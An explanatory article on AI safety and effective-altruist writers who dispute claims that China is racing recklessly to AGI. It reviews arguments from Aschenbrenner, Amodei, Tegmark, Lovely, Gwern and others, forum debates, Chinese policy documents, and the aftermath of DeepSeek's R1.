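# AI safety writers who dispute that China is racing recklessly to AGI

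## The claim that China is racing, and who disputes it

Many American politicians, technology executives and researchers describe the United States and China as rivals in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as people do. In this view, the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Since 2023 a loose group of writers has disputed this, arguing that the Chinese government is not running such a race, that China hawks, who see the country as a threat to be beaten or contained, underestimate how careful the government is about AI, and that it might agree to shared limits.

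Most of these writers come from two overlapping communities, AI safety and effective altruism (EA). People in AI safety work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Both groups publish and argue on the websites LessWrong and the EA Forum. The best-known dissenting text is Garrison Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024).

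The dissenters think a false belief in a race could start a real one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper also warns that Chinese leaders may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

### The case for racing

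In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the most widely read versions of the race narrative, a long essay called Situational Awareness. In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything) could get through decades of weapons research in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead lost 292 people and destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up sharply.

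Aschenbrenner forecast that the Chinese government would race if it came to take AGI seriously, but he did not claim that it was already racing when he wrote. He ranked Chinese models with the second tier of American labs at best, and he thought American companies had bet much more on AI than anyone in China. "If and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", he argued, the Chinese Communist Party will make extraordinary efforts, and it can catch up by building more data centres and power plants than the Americans and stealing the algorithms from badly guarded labs. He wanted a large American lead, partly to allow more time for safety work. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see what it meant to come second, and either could break the deal by sprinting. Evidence from 2024 alone cannot refute his forecast, which would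 be wrong if the Party's leaders came to grasp what AGI would mean and still held back.

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a strategy he called the "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and share AI's benefits with any country that backed it (the carrot), much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace. Support would spread until the remaining adversaries were better off giving up the contest than continuing it. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. He credited the idea to a draft from RAND, an American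 policy research organisation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

Max Tegmark (2024), an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, quotes Amodei's passage in *The Hopium Wars* to attack it. He reads "scaling quickly" as a euphemism for racing to build AGI. He argues that if Western governments adopt the plan, their Chinese counterparts almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. He calls this a "suicide race" because nobody yet knows how to control an AGI, so both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an EA Forum essay, similarly argues that Aschenbrenner presents his story in Situational Awareness as a description of the world, but makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by telling it.

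Many others agree with both men. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), whose authors doubt that any race to AGI has begun, lists OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, a congressional commission and the US government's AI Action Plan among the advocates of racing. The plan calls it "imperative" for America and its allies to win.

### What "racing" can mean

The word covers at least four activities, and a country can go in for any one of them without the others.

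In a state-led race, a government concentrates money, chips and people in a project to reach AGI before a rival. The usual analogy is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The state directed and funded it, no company would have built a bomb to sell, and there was no foreign bomb to copy.

Company pursuit of AGI means firms trying to build AGI on their own initiative, with or without state help. Britain has this without a state-led race. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but no British government has run a project to beat another country to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length a critic who thinks the only real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American.

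A fast follower lets others make the breakthrough, then copies it quickly and cheaply. Aschenbrenner himself gives the example of Yi-34B, a Chinese model that uses essentially the same architecture as Meta's openly released Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. Engineers can copy a model this way without holding any view about AGI.

Government spending on chips can also be ordinary industrial competition. In 2023 the German government was putting billions into a chip factory in Dresden with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and nobody saw this as an attempt to build superintelligence.

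Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. A Chinese subsidy for chip factories shows industrial competition, and a Chinese chief executive's talk about AGI shows company pursuit of it. Either could contribute to a state-led race later, but that claim needs a separate argument.

How fast a country's developers advance is also separate from how much care they take. A lab three years behind the leaders can release a model with no safety testing, while Aschenbrenner imagines a leader that pauses for six months to check that its systems are safe. Willingness to cooperate is separate from both. The American and Soviet governments signed a nuclear test ban in 1963, in the middle of an arms race. Governments can also be cautious without cooperating. Tegmark points out that they adopted safety standards for drugs and aircraft out of self-interest, rather than as a favour to other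 nations. So a strict Chinese AI law would be good evidence of caution but poor evidence that Beijing would sign a treaty.

These questions are all separate from whether a Chinese lead would be worse for the world than an American one. Someone can doubt that China is racing and still think a Chinese lead would be worse.

### Who is "China"?

In the claim "China is racing", the word "China" is as vague as "racing". Oliver Sourbut (2023), an AI safety researcher, was early to make this complaint, in *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*. Sourbut had emailed the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, about its newsletter, and posted the email with a commentary on the EA Forum on 20 September.

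He was criticizing the opening of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #19*, from August 2023, which discussed the advanced chips that companies use to train AI systems. The US government had restricted sales of these chips to China through export controls since October 2022. The newsletter said that the US and China "have been competing for access to these chips for years" and that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access". It listed smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit, and investing in a domestic chip industry.

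Sourbut asked, "Who is this 'China'?" When a country is the subject of a verb, readers usually take it to mean the government or the military. He thought the sentence was plainly false on that reading, because no single body had done all those things in pursuit of one aim. Traders had smuggled chips, while companies such as Alibaba and Baidu had ordered chips that Nvidia, an American firm, had designed to fall just within the legal limit. Sourbut pointed out that these were cases of American and Chinese businesses colluding, which makes them odd examples of competition between their countries. He also thought the competition for chips was fiercest within each country. Google and Microsoft sell to the same customers, so each cares more about the other's chip supply than about Alibaba's.

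He then tried to make the sentence defensible by rewriting it. "China" might mean a government that let its companies hoard chips because it would one day seize the gains, or it might mean the Chinese economy as a whole, though an economy does not make "efforts". Each version needed a premise that the writers had left out. The first needed the large premise that the state could quickly take over the country's AI talent and computing power, and would want to. Sourbut listed this among the points that might decide the whole disagreement, and expected data on it to be hard to find.

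The wording mattered to him because he thought them-against-us language stops people thinking clearly and closes off outcomes that would suit both sides. It is already easy to talk in terms of national blocs, so a careless summary tends to do the same and strengthens the habit in its readers. He guessed, without much confidence, that any AI race in 2023 was between companies, mainly American and British ones, and that governments were as likely to defuse it as to make it worse.

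Stephen Clare agreed that Forum readers know American policies have factions behind them but forget that Chinese policies do too. He rejected Sourbut's claim that nations were not "meaningful players" in AI, pointing out that the US government was restricting chips and that Chinese semiconductor companies stood to receive up to $150 billion in public subsidies. Clare was right about this, but Sourbut's point about grammar still holds. Ben Millwood tried to explain why people lump companies together by country. He said American firms share courts, a language and a culture, and the Chinese government seems readier to commandeer private resources. Sourbut answered that a government able to intervene could just as easily do so to regulate for safety.

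Aidan O'Gara replied for the Center the next day and conceded the point in full. The new text attributes the just-legal chip to Nvidia, treats the smuggled chips separately, and says that "the U.S. government", rather than "the United States", struggles to support domestic factories. O'Gara also cut the sentence about years of competition and wrote that the Center avoids recommending a race with China. This was consistent with the Center's earlier position. In July 2023, a month before the disputed issue, *AI Safety Newsletter #15* had expressed hope that the two countries could "eventually coordinate". If anything, the correction went too far. The new opening leaves out Chinese investment in chip-making, the only item on the old list with real government money behind it, though the heading is still "US-China Competition on AI Chips".

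### The community's own part

Sourbut was writing to people he admired, and the dissenters often argue with colleagues. Tegmark later divided the AI safety community into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". An EA Forum user quoted him in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* and concluded "with dismay" that most of EA, or at least most of its money and influence, is in that camp.

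Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to EA, funded both RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Transformer lists both among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China and AGI. It also cites a WIRED report that traced the 2022 export controls to several officials whose careers had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, led CSET and later became head of RAND. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has funded some of the policy's architects and is also the main funder of Transformer, which is critical of the policy.

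On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The same day, a long argument about how far the community was responsible began on the EA Forum in *Ben_West's Quick takes*, West's page of short posts. West had once found it "a bit silly and self important" to worry that talk of AI's power might set off an arms race, since no defence leader would listen to "random internet charity nerds". He now wrote that they were listening, and gave Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* as the example. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought it plausible that the essay alone had done enough harm to make EA's total impact negative.

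Others rejected the "we". A user called JWS noted that Aschenbrenner now ran an investment firm and no longer seemed to call himself an effective altruist. David Mathers replied that Aschenbrenner had helped run the Future Fund, an EA grant-maker, so he was an effective altruist or had only just stopped being one, but Mathers doubted that this put everyone else at fault. Mathers also asked for hard evidence that Aschenbrenner had influenced the commission. He had searched its report for Aschenbrenner's name without finding it, and no one in the thread produced any evidence. Michael Dickens checked the list of witnesses and found one organisation close to EA, CSET, which had given two testimonies. He skimmed them and found that neither clearly encouraged an arms race. Dickens thought the commissioners had ignored the view of most effective altruists working on AI safety that arms races are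 bad and that AI with the wrong goals is the bigger danger.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was less sure that they believe it. He shared what he called a rumour that key figures in the policy circles around Open Philanthropy "basically agreed with the China part of situational awareness". He thought the rumour was about 50% likely to be true and asked several of those figures to state their views, but none did in the thread. Unlike West, another user, AGB, remembered "we need to beat China" as the mainstream position in EA just before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. AGB quoted an August 2022 post in which the blogger Scott Alexander, explaining why regulation would not slow AI down, wrote, "The biggest problem is China."

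The sharpest disagreement was over CSET. A user called Dicentra remembered its early staff as opponents of escalation who had shown, partly to calm fears of an arms race, that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed. There is some support for this in the *FLI August, 2019 Newsletter*, where Revathi Kumar announced a podcast called "Beyond the Arms Race Narrative" with two CSET experts, Helen Toner and Elsa Kania. Habryka credited Toner with such work but regarded the export controls as a central case of hawkishness, since everything he had read in favour of them was about beating China. Dicentra answered that the controls held Chinese developers back without necessarily speeding the Americans towards AGI.

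In a second thread, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one commenter went further, saying that anyone who wanted to prevent an arms race "couldn't pick a worse policy" to support. Habryka would not go quite that far. He wrote that he had thought the export-control work was harmful at the time, and that watching people celebrate it as a triumph of EA policy was one reason he came to expect the movement's future AI policy efforts to do net harm.

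## Is there evidence of a Chinese race to AGI?

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project-like programme its top recommendation to Congress. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched the commission's report for evidence to support this claim and published *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* the same day.

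### Lovely's case against the commission

Lovely found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend a race to build it. He found summaries of China's wish to build an AI industry that could survive American restrictions, but nothing about a Chinese AGI project. He reasoned that if the commissioners had solid evidence of such a project, they would have published it. So Helberg's claim had no support in the commission's own report, yet Reuters ran it unchallenged in a 300-word story that far more people would read. Lovely wrote, however, that he was "not asserting that China is definitively NOT rushing to build AGI".

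Lovely then looked at what the Chinese government had said. The most quoted document is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017. It set the goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. He read this as an ambition for an industry. The plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 money. The data firm Statista forecast a Chinese AI market of $155 billion for that year and a world market of $827 billion, so the target was only a little above an ordinary forecast. Some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per head in a year, and a government expecting anything like that would be unlikely to set such a low target.

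Lovely's figure leaves out part of the target. In the translation by New America, an American think tank, the plan sets a goal of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry and another of more than 10 trillion yuan (roughly $1.5 trillion at the 2017 exchange rate) for related industries. The plan was therefore much more ambitious than Lovely's comparison suggests. His reading still holds, because both goals measure the output of industries that make or use AI, and both could be met without AGI.

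Lovely also listed mistakes in the commission's report. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model". Its definition of AGI requires systems to be at least as good as people and, in the same sentence, to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it is unclear what the proposed programme would have to build.

He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up, but new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The comparison is a good warning about how claims of a threat spread, but it is not evidence about China. The missile gap was also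 easier to check, because satellites could photograph missiles, while a decision to race can be known to only a few officials for some time.

The main objection on the forums came from a reader called Seth, who also doubted that China was racing but thought Lovely had argued the point badly. Seth argued that a public plan from 2017 is almost useless as a guide to Chinese leaders' private views now, because nearly everyone has changed their mind about AI since then. A government that had decided to race, he reasoned, would probably have decided recently. He added that Lovely complained about missing references but gave few of his own. He also considered the technical errors irrelevant, because people can confuse product names and still be right that AGI would matter enormously.

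Posting as garrison, Lovely agreed that the 2017 plan was not the best guide to Chinese intentions. He said he had also cited newer sources, including Chinese statements on AI safety, and had not wanted to spend months on a full search while an unsupported claim spread. He later appended a comment in which the essayist Gwern relayed a visitor's report that nobody in China was interested in an AI arms race. Lovely still saw the list of errors as a sign of the commission's carelessness. He also went further than in his article, writing that the commission's failure to find evidence was "pretty convincing evidence in itself".

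### How much the silence proves

Whether he was right depends on how likely the report was to contain evidence of a race if China really was racing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that China is racing. Suppose also that, if there was no race, there was still a 5% chance that the commission would print something that looked like evidence by mistake.

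A reader who starts out thinking a race is 50% likely can picture 200 possible worlds, 100 with a race and 100 without. If a real race would have left evidence in the report 60% of the time, the report contains no evidence in 40 of the worlds with a race and 95 of the worlds without one. China is racing in 40 of those 135 worlds, so the reader's estimate should fall from 50% to about 30%. If a real race would have left evidence only 20% of the time, China is racing in 80 of the 175 worlds where the report contains no evidence, and the estimate should fall only to about 46%.

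There are reasons to favour each assumption. The commissioners wanted Congress to pay for a huge programme, so they had a strong incentive to print whatever evidence they had. But they were writing for the public and could not print secrets. They may also have known too little about AI to recognise signs of a Chinese AGI project. Lovely's two complaints therefore conflict, because the more careless the report was, the less anyone can infer about China from what it left out.

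### The fuller case

Other writers looked for evidence about China itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge University's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, had studied talk of an AI race for years. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. At the time, they thought the rhetoric also reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's ambitions for global leadership.

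Ó hÉigeartaigh is blunter in a later essay, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race story do not match how people in China describe their own AI development. He thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let whoever is ahead stay ahead indefinitely, which is close to Aschenbrenner's premise, but he disputes that China is already competing for such a lead.

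He gave more detail in an article for The Wire China with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods are a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. The top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they want it. They do want businesses to adopt AI, so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major investment in a project like the Manhattan Project. They also mention a law of April 2025 that promises private firms stronger rights and points to looser state control, which would be an odd step for a government about to commandeer its AI companies. The claim about advisers is the most interesting, but they name none of them, so readers have to take it on trust.

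In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors finished a longer paper, When the Chips Are Down, and one of them based an article in Transformer on it. The article starts with the government's plans. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it aims to spread a technology through existing industries, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so even this line may refer to widely useful AI rather than a machine that outdoes people at everything.

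The phrase had appeared before in the official account of an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, which called for attention to the development of general artificial intelligence. Hawks can cite this as evidence that Chinese leaders have had AGI in view since a few months after ChatGPT came out, while sceptics can reply that three years later it got one cautious clause in the Five-Year Plan.

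Seth's complaint about the 2017 plan applies to these documents too, because a government with a secret project would leave it out of its published plans. During the Second World War, most members of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what the money was for.

A government's actions are harder to hide. Transformer's main point here is that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. The article calls this a necessary condition for any serious state-led effort. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, proposed a wider set of tests in a February 2026 essay, "Does China care about AGI?", which the reading list Personal Learnings summarises. Chan looks at whether Beijing balances its chip imports or buys all it can, whether it leaves compute spread among companies, and whether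 it promotes open-source models. These tests are useful because their results could count against the sceptics. The case for a state-led race would become much stronger if the government began pooling the country's chips or told its leading companies to stop publishing their models.

The American government has not pooled its country's chips either, and private companies own most of them, so by the compute test neither government is running a state-led race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions, which suggests that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A hawk whose main concern is companies' pursuit of AGI can still be worried while accepting that neither government is leading a race.

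Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want AGI, but Transformer responds that they invest far less than American labs. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree more than American ones about how to reach AGI. The dominant American view is that developers can get there by training language models with ever more compute. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is sceptical. Both he and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Still, as the name of Zhu's institute suggests, some people in China want to build general AI even if they doubt the American method.

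Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks scarcity explains part of the difference. With fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese labs would be unwise to bet everything on compute. But if scarcity is holding them back, that may change when they have more chips and money.

### Who gains from the story

Much of the Transformer article covers Americans who benefit from race talk. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in government money for OpenAI in 2017, telling US intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead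 on AI". In its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data. Helberg later took a senior post in the State Department, and Transformer describes him as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to militaries.

These interests help explain why the claim spread, and they are a good reason to ask for evidence. They do not show that the claim is false, since people can be right about a threat even when they benefit from warning about it. The article acknowledges that some of those who tell the story are true believers with legitimate concerns.

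*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, makes the most careful version of the sceptical case. They find it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing, partly because they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They write that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They also cite evidence for the other side, an October 2025 NBC News story about Chinese talk of superintelligence.

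*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions two other signs of a race. It reports that the Bank of China announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics, and that Chinese authorities warned AI leaders not to travel to the United States, where officials might press them for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. The investment is also consistent with ordinary industrial competition. The travel warning is stronger evidence because it suggests that the government now treats what these people know as a national secret, though it might do the same for engineers in other strategic industries.

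The sceptics' publications are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote four of them. Rendall and his co-authors quote him and cite Lovely, and two of the three had already written *Against racing to AGI*. The facts therefore matter more than the number of papers. The AI+ plan does not mention AGI, the Five-Year Plan barely mentions it, and nobody has pointed to a national pool of compute. These facts make a large state-led race look unlikely as of 2026, but they cannot rule out a small secret programme or a very recent decision to race.

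### Can talk of a race start one?

The sceptics fear that if China is not racing, Americans could provoke it into starting. In their account, American officials and companies say that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world, and that China is trying to be first. Washington acts on this belief by restricting chips, hurrying its own companies along and dropping safety rules. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States means to use AGI against them, and people in Beijing who want a crash programme gain influence at the expense of those who want safety rules. China then starts to race, which Americans take as proof that they were right. *Obsolete* (Lovely, 2026), a book about the industry's attempt to replace human labour, makes this part of a wider argument that fear of foreign rivals is one of several pressures that would make advanced AI dangerous even if engineers solved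 the technical problem of controlling it.

The American side of this account is well documented. Transformer quotes a January 2025 Axios report that the Biden administration calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

There is also evidence that China responds to American pressure, but most of it is about chips and technology policy in general. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the chip restrictions are at least as likely to have encouraged innovation in China as to have held it back. A government whose rival cuts off its chips has good reason to build its own, whatever it thinks about AGI, so this evidence doesn't show that pressure produces a race to AGI.

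The evidence for the effect on arguments inside China is one person's remark, reported second-hand, though it matches what the theory predicts. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

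Nobody has shown that American talk of a race has led China to start racing. By the sceptics' own account, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, the broad chip controls came in 2022, and China was still not racing in 2026. Their evidence that China has stayed out therefore weakens the claim that American talk easily starts a race. They can reply that the effect takes time. The missile gap gives them some support, since the Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles in 1960 but overtook the United States in numbers around 1970, after Kennedy's build-up. How far the American build-up caused the Soviet one is disputed.

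Ó hÉigeartaigh describes another way a government could end up in something like a race, one that doesn't require officials to believe in AGI or decide to race. Some people will push their country to win a race to superintelligence. Others will think superintelligence is a fantasy but support many of the same measures because they want to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology.

The main reply to this is that Beijing acts for its own reasons. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese AI policy has cycled between growth and control since 2017 as leaders changed their view of China's relative technological strength and economic position. On this account, American speeches matter less than whether Chinese leaders think they are falling behind. American policy still matters, because China's relative position depends partly on how good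 American models are and which chips Chinese companies can buy.

Aschenbrenner's forecast is harder for the sceptics to answer. He expected the Party to race once it understood what AGI could do, and it could learn that from the technology itself, whatever Americans said. If he is right, calmer rhetoric from Washington would only delay a Chinese race, though the delay would still help anyone who wants more time for safety research.

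## Could China keep up, and does following count as racing?

Some sceptics went further than Lovely and predicted that China could not compete for AGI even if its leaders wanted to, or that it would be content to come second. Readers can check these predictions against later events, which is much harder to do with claims about what Chinese leaders privately want.

### Chips and censorship

In 2023 a LessWrong user called Eva_B argued that there was no AGI race between the US and China, because China had neither the means nor the wish to build AGI by scaling up large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

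Training these models takes large clusters of advanced chips. American export controls had cut China off from the best chips and the machines that make them, and the Netherlands and Japan had joined in. The Chinese government had been trying to build an advanced chip industry since the 1990s, with poor results. Eva_B thought it extremely unlikely that Chinese factories would learn to make chips good enough for AI data centres, and expected the gap to widen. Nvidia could still sell China a weakened chip, the H800, which Eva_B expected to be good enough for models about the size of GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, but not for much larger ones.

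In the second half of the argument, Eva_B argued that nobody can make a language model avoid a subject with complete reliability, so a powerful Chinese model would sooner or later mention the Tiananmen Square massacre. Eva_B thought that either companies would keep their models weak, or one would release a powerful model that caused a scandal, and the government would shut the company down.

Commenters objected to the post's certainty. One compared it to the claim that Russia had no plans to invade Ukraine, because both meant trusting what a government said over what it did. As evidence of what China was doing, this commenter cited its extensive research on language models and its 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers. Another replied that China had built most of those machines before the export controls, though one of the ten fastest ran on Chinese chips. Others noted that a chip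 shortage whose effects come years later is reassuring only to people who think AGI is far off. Someone also found it odd to fear uncontrollable AI while relying on Chinese officials to notice a dangerous model and switch it off.

### The fast follower

Gwern's comment on Lovely's article in November 2024 predicted instead that China could follow but would not try to lead. Larks (2024) reposted it on the EA Forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Gwern was relaying the report of a visitor, Steve Hsu, an American physicist who has long predicted China's rise.

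In Gwern's account, Chinese science rewards safe work that other researchers will cite, but it is superb at following up a breakthrough once the government sets a clear target. Gwern argued that nobody there would risk a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic support from the country's top leaders, and that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project. The people Hsu met had a "quiet confidence" that if the Americans built something important, China could catch up a few years later, make it more cheaply and take most of the profit. Gwern compared this to the carmaker BYD following Tesla into electric cars.

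Three days after the repost, a user called 1a3orn quoted what Hsu had actually said on his podcast. Hsu had described quiet confidence that China would not "fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He also said there were national plans to build data centres, power them and make the chips for them. Lovely then passed on Hsu's clarification that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, including AGI. Hsu added that people who expect a singularity were rarer in China than in America, and that there were certainly none in the top government posts.

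The correction matters because Gwern had interpreted the confidence as apathy, while Hsu was describing confidence in a plan. Hsu's account still supports the claim that there was no crash programme, but it contradicts the claim that nobody was interested. It is weak evidence on both points because it rests on one traveller's conversations, most of which he said he could not describe.

Gwern gave a longer version the same month in *The State of Chinese AI* (2024), calling it an "extreme bear case" and admitting to knowing no Mandarin. Gwern argued that smugglers could bring in many Nvidia chips, but that these ended up scattered in small lots. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place. Chinese companies would copy each American advance after the Americans had moved on, and so would always seem to be "just 6 months behind". Gwern suggested that readers check later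 whether, after six months, the research result everyone was rushing to imitate was Chinese; whether, after twelve, the world's best AI data centre was in China; and whether, after eighteen, people were choosing a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was clearly better.

### What would winning achieve?

Gwern also asked those who wanted America to race how it would use its lead if it reached AGI a year or two before China. In this scenario, Chinese leaders see that AGI can be built, realise their mistake and start a crash programme of their own. Gwern expanded on the question in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*.

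Gwern asked what the winners of a race to AGI against China would do next. They could sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. They could share the technology to buy China off, or enjoy a year of very fast economic growth and then watch China catch up. Gwern doubted that a government would carry out any of the drastic plans, and thought that without one there was no point in winning. Asking the AGIs for a better idea wouldn't help if the government had already refused to carry out every plan that would work. Gwern thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that Germany had no serious bomb project.

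Aschenbrenner had already offered an answer in Situational Awareness. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead can "cash in" part of it, slowing down at the dangerous moment to make sure its systems are safe. He thought a two-year lead would be enough for this, but not a two-month one. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and the Americans would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Amodei said that if America were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to work on safety, though he allowed that the plan "may be futile".

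This gives the lead a purpose, but the plan depends on how long the lead is. A six-month pause would leave eighteen months of a two-year lead but use up all of a six-month one, assuming China carries on at full speed. Aschenbrenner himself warned that Chinese spies could steal a finished AGI from a badly guarded lab, which would end the lead immediately. A lead over China also doesn't protect a lab from other American companies, which could overtake it if it paused alone.

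China's reaction is another difficulty. The LessWrong post *China Derangement Syndrome* suggests that one thing Americans might mean by losing the race is that China would become strong enough to protect its government from being overthrown, whereas an American victory would let the United States overthrow it. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason not to wait for Aschenbrenner's deal, because China could not rely on a promise of non-interference that the United States could break at will.

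Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot just stop while China continues, but asks what a lead would consist of and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also cites reports that American forces planned operations in Iran with a 20-month-old AI model because certifying newer ones for military use takes so long. A lead of a few months in the laboratory could disappear before any soldier benefited from it. Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence would shorten such delays too, but he would need to prove that as part of his argument.

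Amodei returned to the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, which would protect the American lead during the slowdown. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

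### The reckoning after DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Anyone could download it, and on many tests it came close to OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price. Later that year a LessWrong user collected the community's old predictions in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* and accused the people who made them of being confidently wrong and refusing to admit it.

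One target was Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company and had said on a podcast two years earlier that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Leahy replied that only American companies had been stoking the race at the time, and that others had since joined it, as he had feared they would. He compared himself to someone who said in 2006 that there was no recession and was blamed for it in 2008. The comparison does not quite work, because "we are not in a recession" describes the present, while saying there is no risk from a country is a claim about its future.

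Lovely had a better defence, since his article had left open whether China was racing. He thought R1 had not advanced the frontier of what AI could do, though it might have advanced what AI could do at a given price. He conceded that part of Gwern's comment had aged badly and that DeepSeek had made the Chinese government more interested in AGI.

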